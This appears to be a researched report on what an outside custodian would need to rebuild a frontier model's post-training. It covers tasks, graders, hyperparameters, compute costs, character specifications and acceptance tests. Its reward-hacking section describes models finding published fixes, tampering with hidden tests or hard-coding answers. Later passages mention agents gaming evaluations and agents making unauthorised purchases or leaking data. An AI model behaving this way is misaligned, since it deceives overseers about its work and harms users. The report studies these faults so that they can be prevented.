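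A recent run points to the low end. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that the company and NVIDIA built 2,500 office tasks and trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on them for about 11 hours on 128 GB200 processors. The model's score on a version of AutomationBench rose from 34.0% to 57.7%. If each processor cost $5 an hour, the run cost about $7,000, or less than $3 per task. Buying 2,500 tasks at even $200 each would have cost $500,000. In a run of this size, tasks would cost an outsider far more than the computing wasted on bad ones, so a better reason to pay for quality is that a bad task can teach the model the wrong thing.

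### Difficulty

A model learns nothing from a task when every rollout gets the same score, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The right minimum depends on the group size. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 64 rollouts has a 73% chance of including at least one success, but a group of eight has only a 15% chance. An outsider that can afford only small groups therefore needs easier tasks than a frontier laboratory.

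The tasks should vary in difficulty. Some can start with a success rate of zero, because the model may learn to solve them after practising on easier ones. But a task that nobody solves may be impossible, so a careful vendor has a second expert attempt it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Another wanted tasks to share skills, so that practice on one helps with the next.

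Finding the right tasks can cost nearly as much as making them. Fu and colleagues had another model, GLM-4.7, attempt each task four times and kept the tasks it solved once or twice. This filtering cost $576,000 and left about 9,000 tasks. The total cost of $1.47 million works out to $163 per usable task, close to the bottom of the commercial range, although that total also covered about 13,000 worked solutions for SFT. An outsider would have to repeat the filtering with its own model. NVIDIA also measured rewards before starting RL, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*.

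Halluminate's chief executive estimates that its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models. That is a seller's estimate, but it suggests that old tasks lose value quickly. This would matter less to a custodian, which wants to restore a known level of ability and could use tasks from the period when the original developer trained the model.

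### Reward hacking and faulty graders

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. A coding model may search the internet for the published fix, or search the repository's history for later versions that contain it. Fu and colleagues threw out every recorded attempt that used the command for downloading newer code. In the savings example, a model that could see the test might make the function return 16,927 for that one input.

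Surge blocks network access in its coding and tool-use environments and runs the hidden tests on a fresh copy of the system so that the model can't tamper with them. In the simulated companies, an attempt to reach the software behind the environment scores −0.25. On chart questions, an answer that offers two alternative values scores zero. Plato, another vendor, told Stanciuc that it also checks how an agent reached its result. One founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations."

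Honest mistakes in graders do similar damage. In one task that Fu and colleagues examined, the request required checking a full identification code, but the test accepted the first seven characters. Another request named the file to change and the exact text to replace, which left almost nothing to work out. Expert-written material has faults too. Surge audited the rubrics for its own public document benchmark, removed 49 criteria as broken and regraded 27 with clearer instructions. Its trained model's score rose from 24.2% to 31.0%.

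Such faults often leave signs during training, although each sign has more than one possible cause:

| Sign during training | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Every rollout scores 0, even late in the run | Impossible task, broken container, test that rejects correct answers |
| Nearly every rollout scores 1 from the start | Trivial task, answer visible in the files |
| Reward jumps while scores on separate tests stay flat | Reward hacking |
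| The same solution passes once and fails the next time | Unreliable test, time limit, inconsistent judge |
| Reward from a model judge rises along with answer length | Judge that favours long answers |

None of these signs is conclusive, so somebody has to read a sample of the high-scoring rollouts. Training with even a good grader can have side effects. After Surge trained the model on requests with strict rubrics, the model used far less unrequested bold text, which helped on most tests. But it also put more answers in code blocks, and its success rate on one indentation rule fell from 56.9% to 33.3%.

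Moving an environment to new machines can break it as well. When Fu and colleagues ran SWE-rebench, a public set of coding tasks, the correct fix failed on about 2,500 of 21,300 tasks. Without that check, a custodian would have trained its model on tasks the model could never pass. A custodian should run the reference answer for every task it receives, including those from the original developer.

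### What is openly available

Coding is the best-supplied area. Fu and colleagues compared the main public sets in March 2026:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSWE | 45,300 | 12,800 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,700 | 2,700 |
| SWE-rebench | 21,300 | 3,500 |
| Scale-SWE, public part | 20,200 | 1,200 |
| R2E-Gym, subset | 4,600 | 10 |
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 11 |

Together they hold about 126,000 tasks, before allowing for overlap. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained V3.2, a leading open model of late 2025, on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. An outsider can download several times as many, but most are short bug fixes in Python, and the outsider would have to discard those that don't suit its model.

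Other areas have less. The Environments Hub, a public library run by Prime Intellect, grew from about 400 environments and tests in October 2025 to more than 2,500 a year later. They cover subjects including software engineering, search, tool use, mathematics, science, cybersecurity and simulated robots. Prime Intellect puts open licences on its own contributions. Quality varies, because many come from volunteers working for bounties and some are repackaged benchmarks. An outsider that trains on a repackaged benchmark can't use the same benchmark to test the result.

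NVIDIA has released a more complete set. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 21 environments and 37 datasets, and most of the environments are public in a library called NeMo Gym. They cover mathematics, code, science, instruction following, long documents, conversations with tools and logic puzzles. Two are for safety. One trains the model to refuse needlessly less often, and the other trains it to resist attempts to talk it out of its rules. For its larger Ultra model, NVIDIA added a million RL tasks and 15 environments. The Allen Institute's public RL data for Olmo 3 has no tasks that need a simulated company.

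Machine-made tasks may fill some of the gaps. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes a system that combines existing simulated applications into longer tasks. Once the applications exist, each candidate task takes about 4,000 tokens, which cost six cents at $15 per million. In a sample of 100, every reference solution ran and passed its checks. In smaller samples, skipping a required step always prevented full marks. These results show that the graders work, but the tasks may still not reflect how people ask for work and what they forget to mention.

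### What is missing

Long office tasks are the largest gap. Halluminate's own benchmark gives an idea of what the laboratories buy. Deal professionals wrote and reviewed its 88 tasks, basing them on anonymised company acquisitions. In one, the model has to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms keep changing. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51% across the benchmark. Somebody has to write each such task, supply consistent documents and decide what counts as a mistake, which helps explain why few are free.

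Training on other material can make up for part of this. Surge trained a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super only on questions about PDF documents, and its pass rate on AutomationBench's office tasks rose by 8.0 points. The version trained on simulated companies gained 12.7 points. The document training taught the model to look for information before acting, but not to respect a company's rules. The share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, while training on simulated companies lowered it from 37.3% to 32.5%.

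The other gap, data from real users, is harder to fill with money. A company with a popular product can turn the requests its assistant handles badly into tasks. Cursor builds training tasks from its users' data. Kourabi and Patel point out that Google could do the same with Sheets and Docs, although they think internal politics may slow it down. An outsider can hire accountants to invent realistic requests, but it can't buy a record of what millions of people asked one particular assistant. A custodian would have to get that record from the developer, where privacy law and the developer's promises to its users allow it.

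Laboratories also build more environments themselves than they used to, partly to keep their priorities secret, so some of what shaped a frontier model was never for sale. A handover order should therefore name the developer's environments and graders as well as the weights. The order might not cover environments and graders the developer bought, because the vendor's contract may prohibit passing them on.

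### Whether vendors would sell to an outsider

Kourabi and Patel write that most of these vendors keep their environments closed and supply them under exclusive contracts. An outsider could not buy those same environments, but could probably buy similar new ones. Exclusive and non-exclusive deals have different prices, which shows that vendors offer both. Halluminate counts four of the five leading closed American laboratories as paying customers, so selling to one has not stopped it from selling to others. Kourabi and Patel also believe that Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

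The vendors' limited capacity and commercial interests are more likely to be obstacles. In January 2026, nearly all the specialist vendors had fewer than 20 employees and served one to three customers. A company in that position might refuse to help a regulator retrain its largest customer's model. Halluminate is concentrating on frontier laboratories for now because their models let it work on the hardest problems. A custodian placing a single order would offer less repeat business than a laboratory.

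Larger data companies such as Surge, Mercor and Turing are a more promising source because they can assign many experts to a project quickly, but they would have to consider their other customers. Several laboratories mostly stopped buying from Scale AI after Meta absorbed much of it, because they did not want Meta to learn what data they wanted. A custodian would likewise have to assure a vendor's other customers that it would not learn their priorities.

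An outside party would also need a grader. Four of Surge's five sets use GPT-6.1 Sol to score answers, so a buyer of the tasks would still depend on other developers. The outside party could use an open model instead, but would have to check its scores against human scores before training. It would also have to measure the success rates itself or let the vendor run the secret weights.

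## Undocumented settings and the cost of finding them

An outside party that has tasks and graders still has to choose the settings, called hyperparameters, for each training run. They include the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the number of tasks in a batch and when to stop. The base weights contain no record of the values the developer used in post-training, and published reports leave many of them out.

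### What goes wrong when a setting is off

Most bad settings produce visible signs. The table lists the main settings and what an engineer would typically see.

| Setting | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Scores hardly move | Loss jumps, or the text breaks down into repetition |
| Tasks per batch | Reward swings widely between steps | The model gets few updates for the computing spent |
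| Attempts per task (group size) | Many groups all fail or all succeed | Generation costs more with little extra gain |
| Sampling temperature | Attempts at a task look alike | Attempts turn incoherent |
| Length limit | Many answers break off unfinished | A few very long attempts hold up each step |
| KL penalty (on drifting from an earlier version) | Reward rises while other skills get worse | The model barely changes |
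| Share of one kind of data | That skill stalls | Other skills decline |
| Number of steps | Scores are still rising at the end | Separate test scores fall while reward rises |

Different problems can produce the same signs, so the signs rarely identify the cause. If the reward stays flat, the learning rate may be too low, the tasks too hard or the attempts too similar. An engineer usually has to change one setting, run the training again and compare the results. Testing every combination of three values for each of the eight settings would take 3⁸, or 6,561, runs. Teams therefore vary a few settings at a time, often on a smaller model. Z.ai did this for GLM-4.5, and the comparison curves in its report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), come from a small experimental model instead of the released one.

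A run can also look healthy for a long time before it fails. *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (2026) lists RL runs of 300 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One run on school mathematics had no correction for differences between the model that generated the attempts and the model in training. Its accuracy peaked at 82.2%, but was 10 points below that at step 120 and ended at 72.3%. Comparable runs with a correction finished within a point of their peaks, although one other setting also differed. In the failed run, the measured gap between the two models did not pass the paper's warning threshold until step 159, so regular accuracy tests would have caught the problem earlier.

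Some choices that matter would not appear on a list of hyperparameters. GLM-5, a later model from Z.ai, saves compute by attending only to the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens. Fast routines for picking those tokens could make slightly different selections from the same input. According to *GLM-5* (2026), these routines caused performance to fall drastically after only a few RL steps, and a slower routine that always makes the same selection fixed the problem. A team that had every learning rate and batch size from the original run but used a different routine could still have failed.

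### Published advice conflicts

An outsider could start with other developers' published settings, but these often differ. One example is sampling temperature, which controls how much the model's attempts vary. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of compounding the interest in the savings question and a 20% chance of ignoring compounding. A temperature of 0.6 changes these chances to 91% and 9%, while 1.4 changes them to 73% and 27%.

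The reports on Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 describe opposite temperature schedules. Moonshot AI started with a high temperature for Kimi K2 and lowered it, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), while Z.ai raised the temperature for GLM-4.5 whenever the average reward levelled off. In the Interconnects discussion, Finbarr Timbers recalls this conflict as being between two later models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, but the RL sections of their reports describe no temperature schedule.

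Each developer gives a sensible reason. Moonshot wanted varied answers early in training, so that the model would find good strategies, and wanted reliable answers later. Z.ai observed that a model becomes more certain as it trains, so its answers vary less and less at a fixed temperature. If training moves the odds in the savings example from 80–20 to 98–2, the model will choose the second option 2% of the time at a temperature of 1, down from 20%. Raising the temperature to 1.4 increases that to about 6%.

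Z.ai's advice is easier to follow because it includes a test. The team periodically tried a range of temperatures on held-out problems and chose the highest that kept the score within 1% of the best. An outsider can repeat that procedure on any model. Moonshot's description of its schedule gives no temperatures or step counts.

Other experiments suggest that no single value or schedule suits every run. NVIDIA tried temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in RL for coding with an 8-billion-parameter model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that the lower temperatures made training more stable but produced a model that was worse at coding, while high ones risked a runaway increase in the randomness of the model's output. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) cites evidence that the best temperature depends on the prompt, its difficulty and the stage of training. Moonshot and Z.ai may therefore both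 have been right about their own models.

#### Length limits and unfinished attempts

Developers also disagree about how long the model's answers may be during RL. Earlier research had recommended starting with a short limit and raising it in stages. Z.ai tried this on a model that SFT had already taught to write answers of up to 64,000 tokens. It found that RL with shorter limits made the model lose that ability, and that the final stage at the full limit did not restore it. Starting RL at 64,000 tokens gave a better result.

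When training Kimi K2, Moonshot set a token budget for each type of task, cut off answers that exceeded it and penalised them. This made the answers more concise, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that models trained under rigid budgets kept their reasoning short even when they later had room for more, and so did worse on hard problems. Moonshot therefore alternated between periods with a budget and periods without one, and enforced the budget only on problems the model already solved often enough. In a test on an earlier Kimi model, this cut the length of answers by 25–30% with little effect on scores. The report gives symbols for the required success rate and the length of each period, but no values.

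The training software also needs a rule for attempts that run too long. Suppose the model tries the savings question eight times, with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one attempt that hits the length limit. If the unfinished attempt counts as a failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the attempt gets an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes all its tokens less probable, including any correct working. If the software discards the attempt, the mean reward of the other seven is 0.29 and the model learns nothing from the unfinished one. This avoids penalizing correct working, but it also removes the penalty for running too long.

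Kimi K2's training used the first approach, with an added penalty. For agent tasks, GLM-5's training discarded any attempt that began under a model version too far behind the current one. This mostly affects long attempts. The GLM-5 report does not give the cut-off.

#### Penalties for drifting

A KL penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a reference version of itself. Z.ai omitted the penalty from RL for GLM-4.5 and from reasoning RL for GLM-5, in the second case to speed up improvement. Moonshot kept a penalty for K2 and K2.5 but measured drift from the version of the model that generated the attempts rather than from the SFT model.

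Two teams that both use a KL penalty may compute it with different formulas. Let d be the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability under the model to its probability under the reference model. Three common estimates of the KL divergence are d, d²/2 and e^−d − 1 + d. The table shows the value of each for a single token.

| Model's probability | Reference's probability | d | d²/2 | e^−d − 1 + d |
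|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.005 | 4.61 | 10.60 | 3.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | −3.91 | 7.65 | 45.09 |

The first and third formulas both give the true divergence when averaged over many tokens written by the model, so either would look right on a graph. The formulas behave differently as part of the loss. With the first, the adjustments from different tokens cancel out on average, so the penalty has no effect unless the software subtracts it from the reward instead. The second pushes the model back towards the reference as intended. The third also pushes it back, but it acts like a penalty on the divergence from the reference to the model, which weights the tokens differently. An outsider who copies a penalty coefficient into software with a different formula may get a much stronger or weaker penalty than the original team used.

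#### Batch shapes, averaging and the place of DPO

Even well-documented settings may not work with different training problems. For reasoning RL, Z.ai trained GLM-5 with 32 attempts per problem and a batch size of 32. If the batch size counts problems, as seems likely, each step had 1,024 attempts. Each step for Olmo 3 Think also had 1,024, split into eight attempts at each of 128 problems. Z.ai chose problems that its previous model rarely or never solved, and a group of eight attempts at one of those would seldom include a success. An outsider who combined Z.ai's hard problems with the Allen Institute's group size would waste most of the computing.

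The reports also differ on how to average over tokens. Suppose a correct attempt has 1,000 tokens and a wrong one has 9,000. Averaging over all tokens gives the wrong attempt 90% of the weight, while averaging within each attempt first gives each attempt half. Z.ai found in its GLM-4.5 experiments that the first method made RL for coding converge faster, and the formulas for Olmo 3 and Kimi K2.5 also use it. But Z.ai's formula for reasoning RL in GLM-5 uses the second.

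Developers even disagree about which stages to include. Timbers says that nearly every leading recipe except Olmo 3's has dropped DPO. Nathan Lambert suspects that DPO helps less when a laboratory generates SFT data from its own models, because it mainly reduces the mismatch caused by imitating other models' answers. He still thinks it works for a team trying to get a new recipe working. Timbers points out that NVIDIA saw large gains in Nemotron 3 Super from a traditional stage of RL on human preferences, which had also gone out of fashion. He suspects that some of these changes owe more to fashion than to careful experiments. An outsider that starts with other models' answers is in much the same position as the Allen Institute, so it has more reason to follow Olmo 3 than to follow the larger laboratories.

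### How much computing the search takes

Published settings are only a starting point, so teams run many trials. The Allen Institute compared learning rates for Olmo 3's SFT stage in four runs and averaged two of them, at 0.00005 and 0.00008. Morrison and colleagues count only those two as final runs, so about half the computing even in this last comparison went to development.

Development here means all the experiments, failed runs and comparisons before the final runs. It took 82.2% of the GPU-hours across the whole Olmo 3 family, including pretraining but excluding synthetic data generation. The share was higher in every post-training stage. Dividing 1 by the remaining share gives the total as a multiple of the final runs, so if development takes 90%, the whole effort takes ten times as many GPU-hours as the final runs.

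The costs in the table cover both model sizes and both the Think and Instruct versions, at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | Development share | Whole effort as a multiple of the final runs | Cost of the whole effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 14.1 | $600,000 |
| DPO | 97.1% | 34.6 | $135,000 |
| RL, updating weights | 92.9% | 14.1 | $1,006,000 |
| RL, generating attempts | 91.3% | 11.4 | $1,819,000 |
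| **All post-training** | **92.2%** | **12.9** | **$3,560,000** |

The final runs account for only $277,000 of that total. DPO has the highest multiple because its final runs were cheap, but RL took almost four-fifths of the money. An outsider should therefore look for savings mainly in RL. The institute's RL experiments covered rewards and ways of generating attempts as well as numerical settings.

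Each added stage brings its own choices to test. In an earlier study, mainly of pretraining, Morrison and another group of colleagues found a development share of only about 50%. In the newer study, Morrison and colleagues count at least six major rounds of development in the Olmo 3 pipeline.

Lambert's book on post-training gives a wider range, saying that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs (*Appendix C. Practical Issues*, Manning). For Tülu 3, the institute ran thousands of experiments and evaluations at around 7 billion parameters before it had the final model. Olmo 3's multiples are near the bottom of Lambert's range, perhaps because the team built on Tülu 3.

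Company accounts also show that final training runs are a small part of total spending on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that total with the estimated cost of released models at three companies.

| Company | Research computing over about a year | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
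|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents for their stock market listings. The researchers estimated the cost of the final runs from published model details and assumptions about processor prices and efficiency, so the shares are uncertain. The shares also cover pretraining, basic research and unreleased models. They support the general pattern in Olmo 3, but they don't give an outsider a reliable multiple for post-training alone.

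### Whether a follower can skip the search

A follower might avoid much of this expense, since the leading laboratories have already found out what works. Denain and Wu note that ideas spread through publications and rumours, and that a follower can train on a leading model's outputs or study its behaviour to work out how its developer built it. They add that even knowing something is possible helps a team choose what to try.

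If followers do save this way, final runs should take a larger share of their research spending than of OpenAI's. MiniMax fits that prediction, and Anthropic says the company made heavy use of Claude's outputs. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without the final training of its video model, Hailuo, although that figure is too low because the total still includes research on video. Denain and Wu conclude that three uncertain data points are not enough to settle the question.

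The share is also an indirect measure. A company that saves money by copying known methods may spend it on new experiments, and its share would then look like a leader's. In absolute terms, MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less than OpenAI, but they also trained smaller models, so the gap doesn't show how much they saved by copying.

A custodian has an advantage over an ordinary follower because it isn't trying to beat anyone else's model. It can choose a method that several developers have used successfully and stop once the model is good enough. The Allen Institute's history shows how much a settled recipe can save. When Timbers asks how the team moved from Tülu 3 to OLMo 2, which came out a month later, Lambert answers, "We just applied the recipe." But the team was reusing its own organisation's recipe, data and software on a model of similar ability.

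Published work is less useful for choices that depend on the particular base weights. Two OLMo checkpoints with the same starting score responded very differently to the same RL, so an outsider can't assume that another team's learning rate or stopping point will suit its own model. Published settings mainly narrow the range of values to test. The outsider also has to match task difficulty to its model and find the faults in its own software.

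As a rough estimate of what that is worth, if an outsider could skip three-quarters of the development work for Olmo 3's post-training, the remaining experiments would cost about $820,000 and the final runs $277,000. The total would be about four times the cost of the final runs, instead of 13 times. The three-quarters figure is an assumption, and a less experienced team might save much less.

The developer could remove most of the uncertainty with almost no effort by handing over its settings, which take up very little space. A handover order should cover the configuration files of the final runs, the exact software versions, the training logs and the records of failed experiments. A custodian correcting a fault will need to change something, and only the failed experiments show which changes are dangerous.

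### People and organisation

Even with all those files, somebody has to understand the recipe well enough to change it. Lambert says companies and nonprofits ask him for advice on post-training, but he can't offer much unless he spends 20 hours a week on the details of their recipe. He adds that even a fully documented recipe is hard to modify and study. This matters more to a custodian, who wants to change the result, than to someone who only wants to repeat a run.

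An organisation's size also limits which recipes it can use. Lambert describes much of modern post-training as managing an "org chart", because separate groups have to turn data and compute into parts of one model. The Allen Institute wanted to beat Llama 3's post-training but could not expand its staff to match Meta's, so it used three stages with distinct purposes and kept nearly the same structure for Olmo 3.

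The institute also chose to add reasoning to its existing recipe rather than rebuild DeepSeek-R1's. Lambert calls this an easier task, but he thinks recipes built around large-scale RL leave more room for improvement. He isn't sure, though, that they would have helped models as small as Olmo 3.

A new team can still produce a strong model if it keeps its recipe simple. Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 by training three broad specialists, merging them by SFT on their answers, and finishing with another round of RL. Lambert called this a conservative recipe, and Timbers thinks that was a good choice. He has repeatedly seen recipes become too complex and fail when teams changed too much at once. A simple recipe would also make it easier for a custodian to trace an unexpected change in behaviour to the stage that caused it.

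Hiring experienced people would help, because much of this knowledge isn't written down. Someone who has watched hundreds of runs will recognise a bad reward curve sooner than someone working from a list of symptoms. But the people who know a particular model best work for its developer, and a custodian may not be able to hire or rely on them. A court could order the developer to make some of them available, at least to answer questions.

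### How far AI agents can supply the labour

AI agents could do some of this work. They can start runs, watch the training curves, diagnose crashes and try the next setting at any hour. Z.ai already uses agents to build terminal tasks. One agent writes each task, and another checks and improves it. Searching for a learning rate also suits an agent because every trial ends in a score.

Other decisions are harder to hand over to agents. When RL improved Olmo 3 Instruct's mathematics but lowered its chat score, someone had to decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile. An agent given only the average score might accept a loss that matters to users, or raise the average by tuning the model to the tests. The custodian would need to keep a separate set of tests that the agents cannot access, and have people read samples of the model's answers.

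Agents save labour, but not necessarily computing. Morrison and colleagues expect that automated systems for improving recipes could raise development costs further, because they make it easy to run more experiments. A custodian with a fixed budget would have to limit how many runs its agents could start.

An outsider would probably get less from agents than a leading laboratory does. The laboratory's researchers can combine agents with their own tested pipeline, records of past experiments and large amounts of computing. Leading laboratories also have stronger models than they release, so an outsider would have to use weaker ones. An outsider using a public model through a paid service would have to show its code and logs to another company, possibly the developer whose model it was trying to correct. Running an open-weight model on the custodian's own machines would avoid this, but the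 model would be less capable.

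## Restoring refusals and character, and testing the result

An outside party with tasks, graders and workable settings can train a capable model, but it still has to decide how the model should behave. Even after mid-training, a base model has no settled policy on what to refuse, whose instructions to put first or how to speak. If asked where to buy steroids, it might continue with a doctor's warning, a seller's price list or an argument on a bodybuilding forum. Somebody has to write down what counts as a good answer before the outside party can train the model to give one.

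### The written specification and the training behind it

Part of that writing is already public. Anthropic has published its constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has published its Model Spec, so an outsider could adopt either as its target. The Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Users and business customers cannot override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Defaults apply until somebody asks for something else, so a user can usually get the model to make fun of them. The Model Spec also includes short examples of approved and rejected replies. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply provides the plan, while the rejected one starts with ethical objections.

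OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants but leaves out the training recipe and some internal policy distinctions. OpenAI adds that safety boundaries, personality and honest expressions of uncertainty often need different training techniques. An outsider with the spec would still lack the training prompts, the instructions to the graders and the proportions of the data mix. Anthropic also keeps the corresponding material for Claude private.

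Those missing pieces include decisions that the specification doesn't settle. Suppose it asks for both frank advice and respect for the user's choices. For the savings question, one grader might prefer a reply that tells the user to move the £12,000, and another might prefer one that sets out the options without recommending any. Both graders would be following the specification. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes the general point that annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion because they have to settle whatever conflicts a specification leaves open.

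Some of a model's behaviour depends on the instructions supplied with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions can lead to mistakes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data. The older GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unintended outcome in 18.8% of these tests, but in only 8.0% when its instructions included a policy on when to stop and ask for approval. A custodian that restored Sol's weights exactly but lacked that policy would have a model that made such mistakes more than twice as often. A handover order should therefore cover the developer's standing instructions to the model.

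### Turning a document into behaviour

Developers have published three main ways of training a model on a written document. Anthropic introduced the oldest, constitutional AI, in 2022:

1. The model answers a difficult request.
2. The same model criticises its answer in the light of a written principle, then rewrites it.
3. SFT trains the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The model writes pairs of new answers, and a model picks the one that fits a principle better.
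5. Those choices train a reward model, which then supplies the reward for RL.

People write the principles and models produce most of the examples and comparisons, so an outsider can repeat the method without hiring thousands of raters. The results will, however, depend on how the judging model interprets each principle.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, teaches a reasoning model to recall the developer's specification and reason about it before answering. The developer gives the model a request along with the relevant part of the specification, and the model writes out its reasoning and a reply. A judge model that also has the specification discards poor examples. SFT then uses the rest with the specification removed from the prompt, so the model has to learn its content. RL follows, again with a judge that has the specification. OpenAI still uses such techniques but says they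 are not a complete solution, because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

The third method trains manner and values more than refusals. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released what they describe as the first open implementation of the character training that frontier laboratories do privately. They wrote constitutions for 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and sycophantic ones. Each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements. Training had two stages.

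In the first stage, GLM-4.5-Air received the constitution and answered prompts in character, while the model in training answered the same prompts without it. DPO trained the model to prefer the in-character answers. In the second stage, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 replies to ten reflective prompts, such as a request for an encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 transcripts was meant to teach details of the character that the constitution did not spell out.

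Maiya and colleagues tested whether the character was more than a role the model would drop when asked. They added instructions to 500 prompts telling the model to stop role-playing and respond naturally, then used a separate classifier to identify the persona from each reply. Averaged across the models, the classifier was right more often after the full training than when the persona came from a system prompt or from direct changes to the model's internal activity. In a second test, the first reply in each conversation came from the original model, before this training. The user then asked for more, and the trained model had to return to its own character. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

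| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own transcripts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage clearly helped, and 12,000 transcripts is very few compared with the 2.25 million SFT examples for Olmo 3 Think. But the experiment leaves two gaps for a custodian. All three models were already finished assistants, so the training changed an existing character rather than building one from base weights. The personas were also easy to tell apart. A classifier that can distinguish a sarcastic reply from a poetic one may not detect that a rebuilt assistant recommends an accountant slightly more readily than the original did.

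### Safety in open recipes

Open recipes offer less for safety than for mathematics or code. Safety examples make up only about 4% of Olmo 3 Think's SFT set. DeepSeek-R1 generated the answers in those examples, so an outsider that reuses them will get a model that declines many dangerous requests, but which requests it declines and how it words its refusals will follow DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA's public collection adds only two RL environments for safety.

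Safety scores can also change when nobody has added safety data. They rose in AIML-TUDA's longer RL run on the 7B Think model but could fall in another run, so a team should run its safety tests after every stage.

Maiya and colleagues say open post-training still aims only at helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a goal they consider dated. That goal would probably be enough to produce a usable assistant, but it is much too general to restore a particular one.

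### Whether one specification gives one character

The character-training experiment offers some evidence that training different models on the same document makes their characters more similar. The researchers had each model choose between pairs of traits drawn from a list of about 150 single words, such as *pedantic* or *supportive*, and a judge model inferred from each reply which trait the model had picked. They used 25,000 such choices to rank the traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same "loving" constitution, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

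That is a large change, but the three models shared a teacher as well as a constitution, and they were trained mostly on the same kinds of prompts and with the same settings. A custodian would have only the constitution in common with the original developer, so 0.87 is probably optimistic. A ranking of broad traits is also weak evidence of how a model behaves in hard cases.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, concentrated on hard cases. They drew pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had models write requests that set the two against each other. In one, a manager with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely cut costs by half, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered. For each value in the pair, another model scored each answer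 from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). The disagreement on request x among a set of models M is

D(x, M) = max over the two values v of std( rᵢᵛ for i in M )

where rᵢᵛ is model i's score on value v. If two models score 5 and 2 on the same value, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. Of 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models.

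Most of those models followed different specifications, so comparing the five OpenAI models that were all meant to follow the Model Spec is more useful. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer complied with it.

| Requests | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among the five | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

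In the 17.9%, the five models gave very different answers, and the judges accepted all of them. Checking a rebuilt model against the specification would therefore not show whether it had the original's character. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.42. Together, these figures imply that the judges would have agreed about 48% of the time by chance.

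The researchers chose these requests to be difficult, and the five models differ in size and age, so the figures exaggerate how far two careful rebuilds of one model would diverge. A rebuild from an identical specification would probably have a recognisably similar character but still decide many borderline cases differently. Zhang and colleagues found 9,245 distinct requests on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed strongly, although one company had trained both. Since the developer's own models differ from one another, a custodian needn't aim for a perfect match. It could measure D between the original and the rebuild, then compare the result with D between two successive versions of the original.

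### An acceptance test

Before releasing a rebuilt model, a custodian would need to agree on which tests the model must pass. The list below is one possible set, and each test compares the rebuilt model with the original assistant on the same requests and with the same tools.

| Area | What to run | What should stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | New problems in each domain people use | A clear drop in any one domain, whatever the average |
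| Regressions | Ordinary tasks the original did reliably, in its usual tools | Tasks that now fail repeatedly |
| Harmful requests | Single requests and long conversations in every area the policy covers | More unsafe answers |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | Medical, legal, historical and security questions | More refusals or needless warnings |
| Honesty | Tasks with a missing tool or a step that fails | Reports of work the model did not do |
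| Long agent tasks | Office and coding work with limits on permission | Actions outside the assignment |
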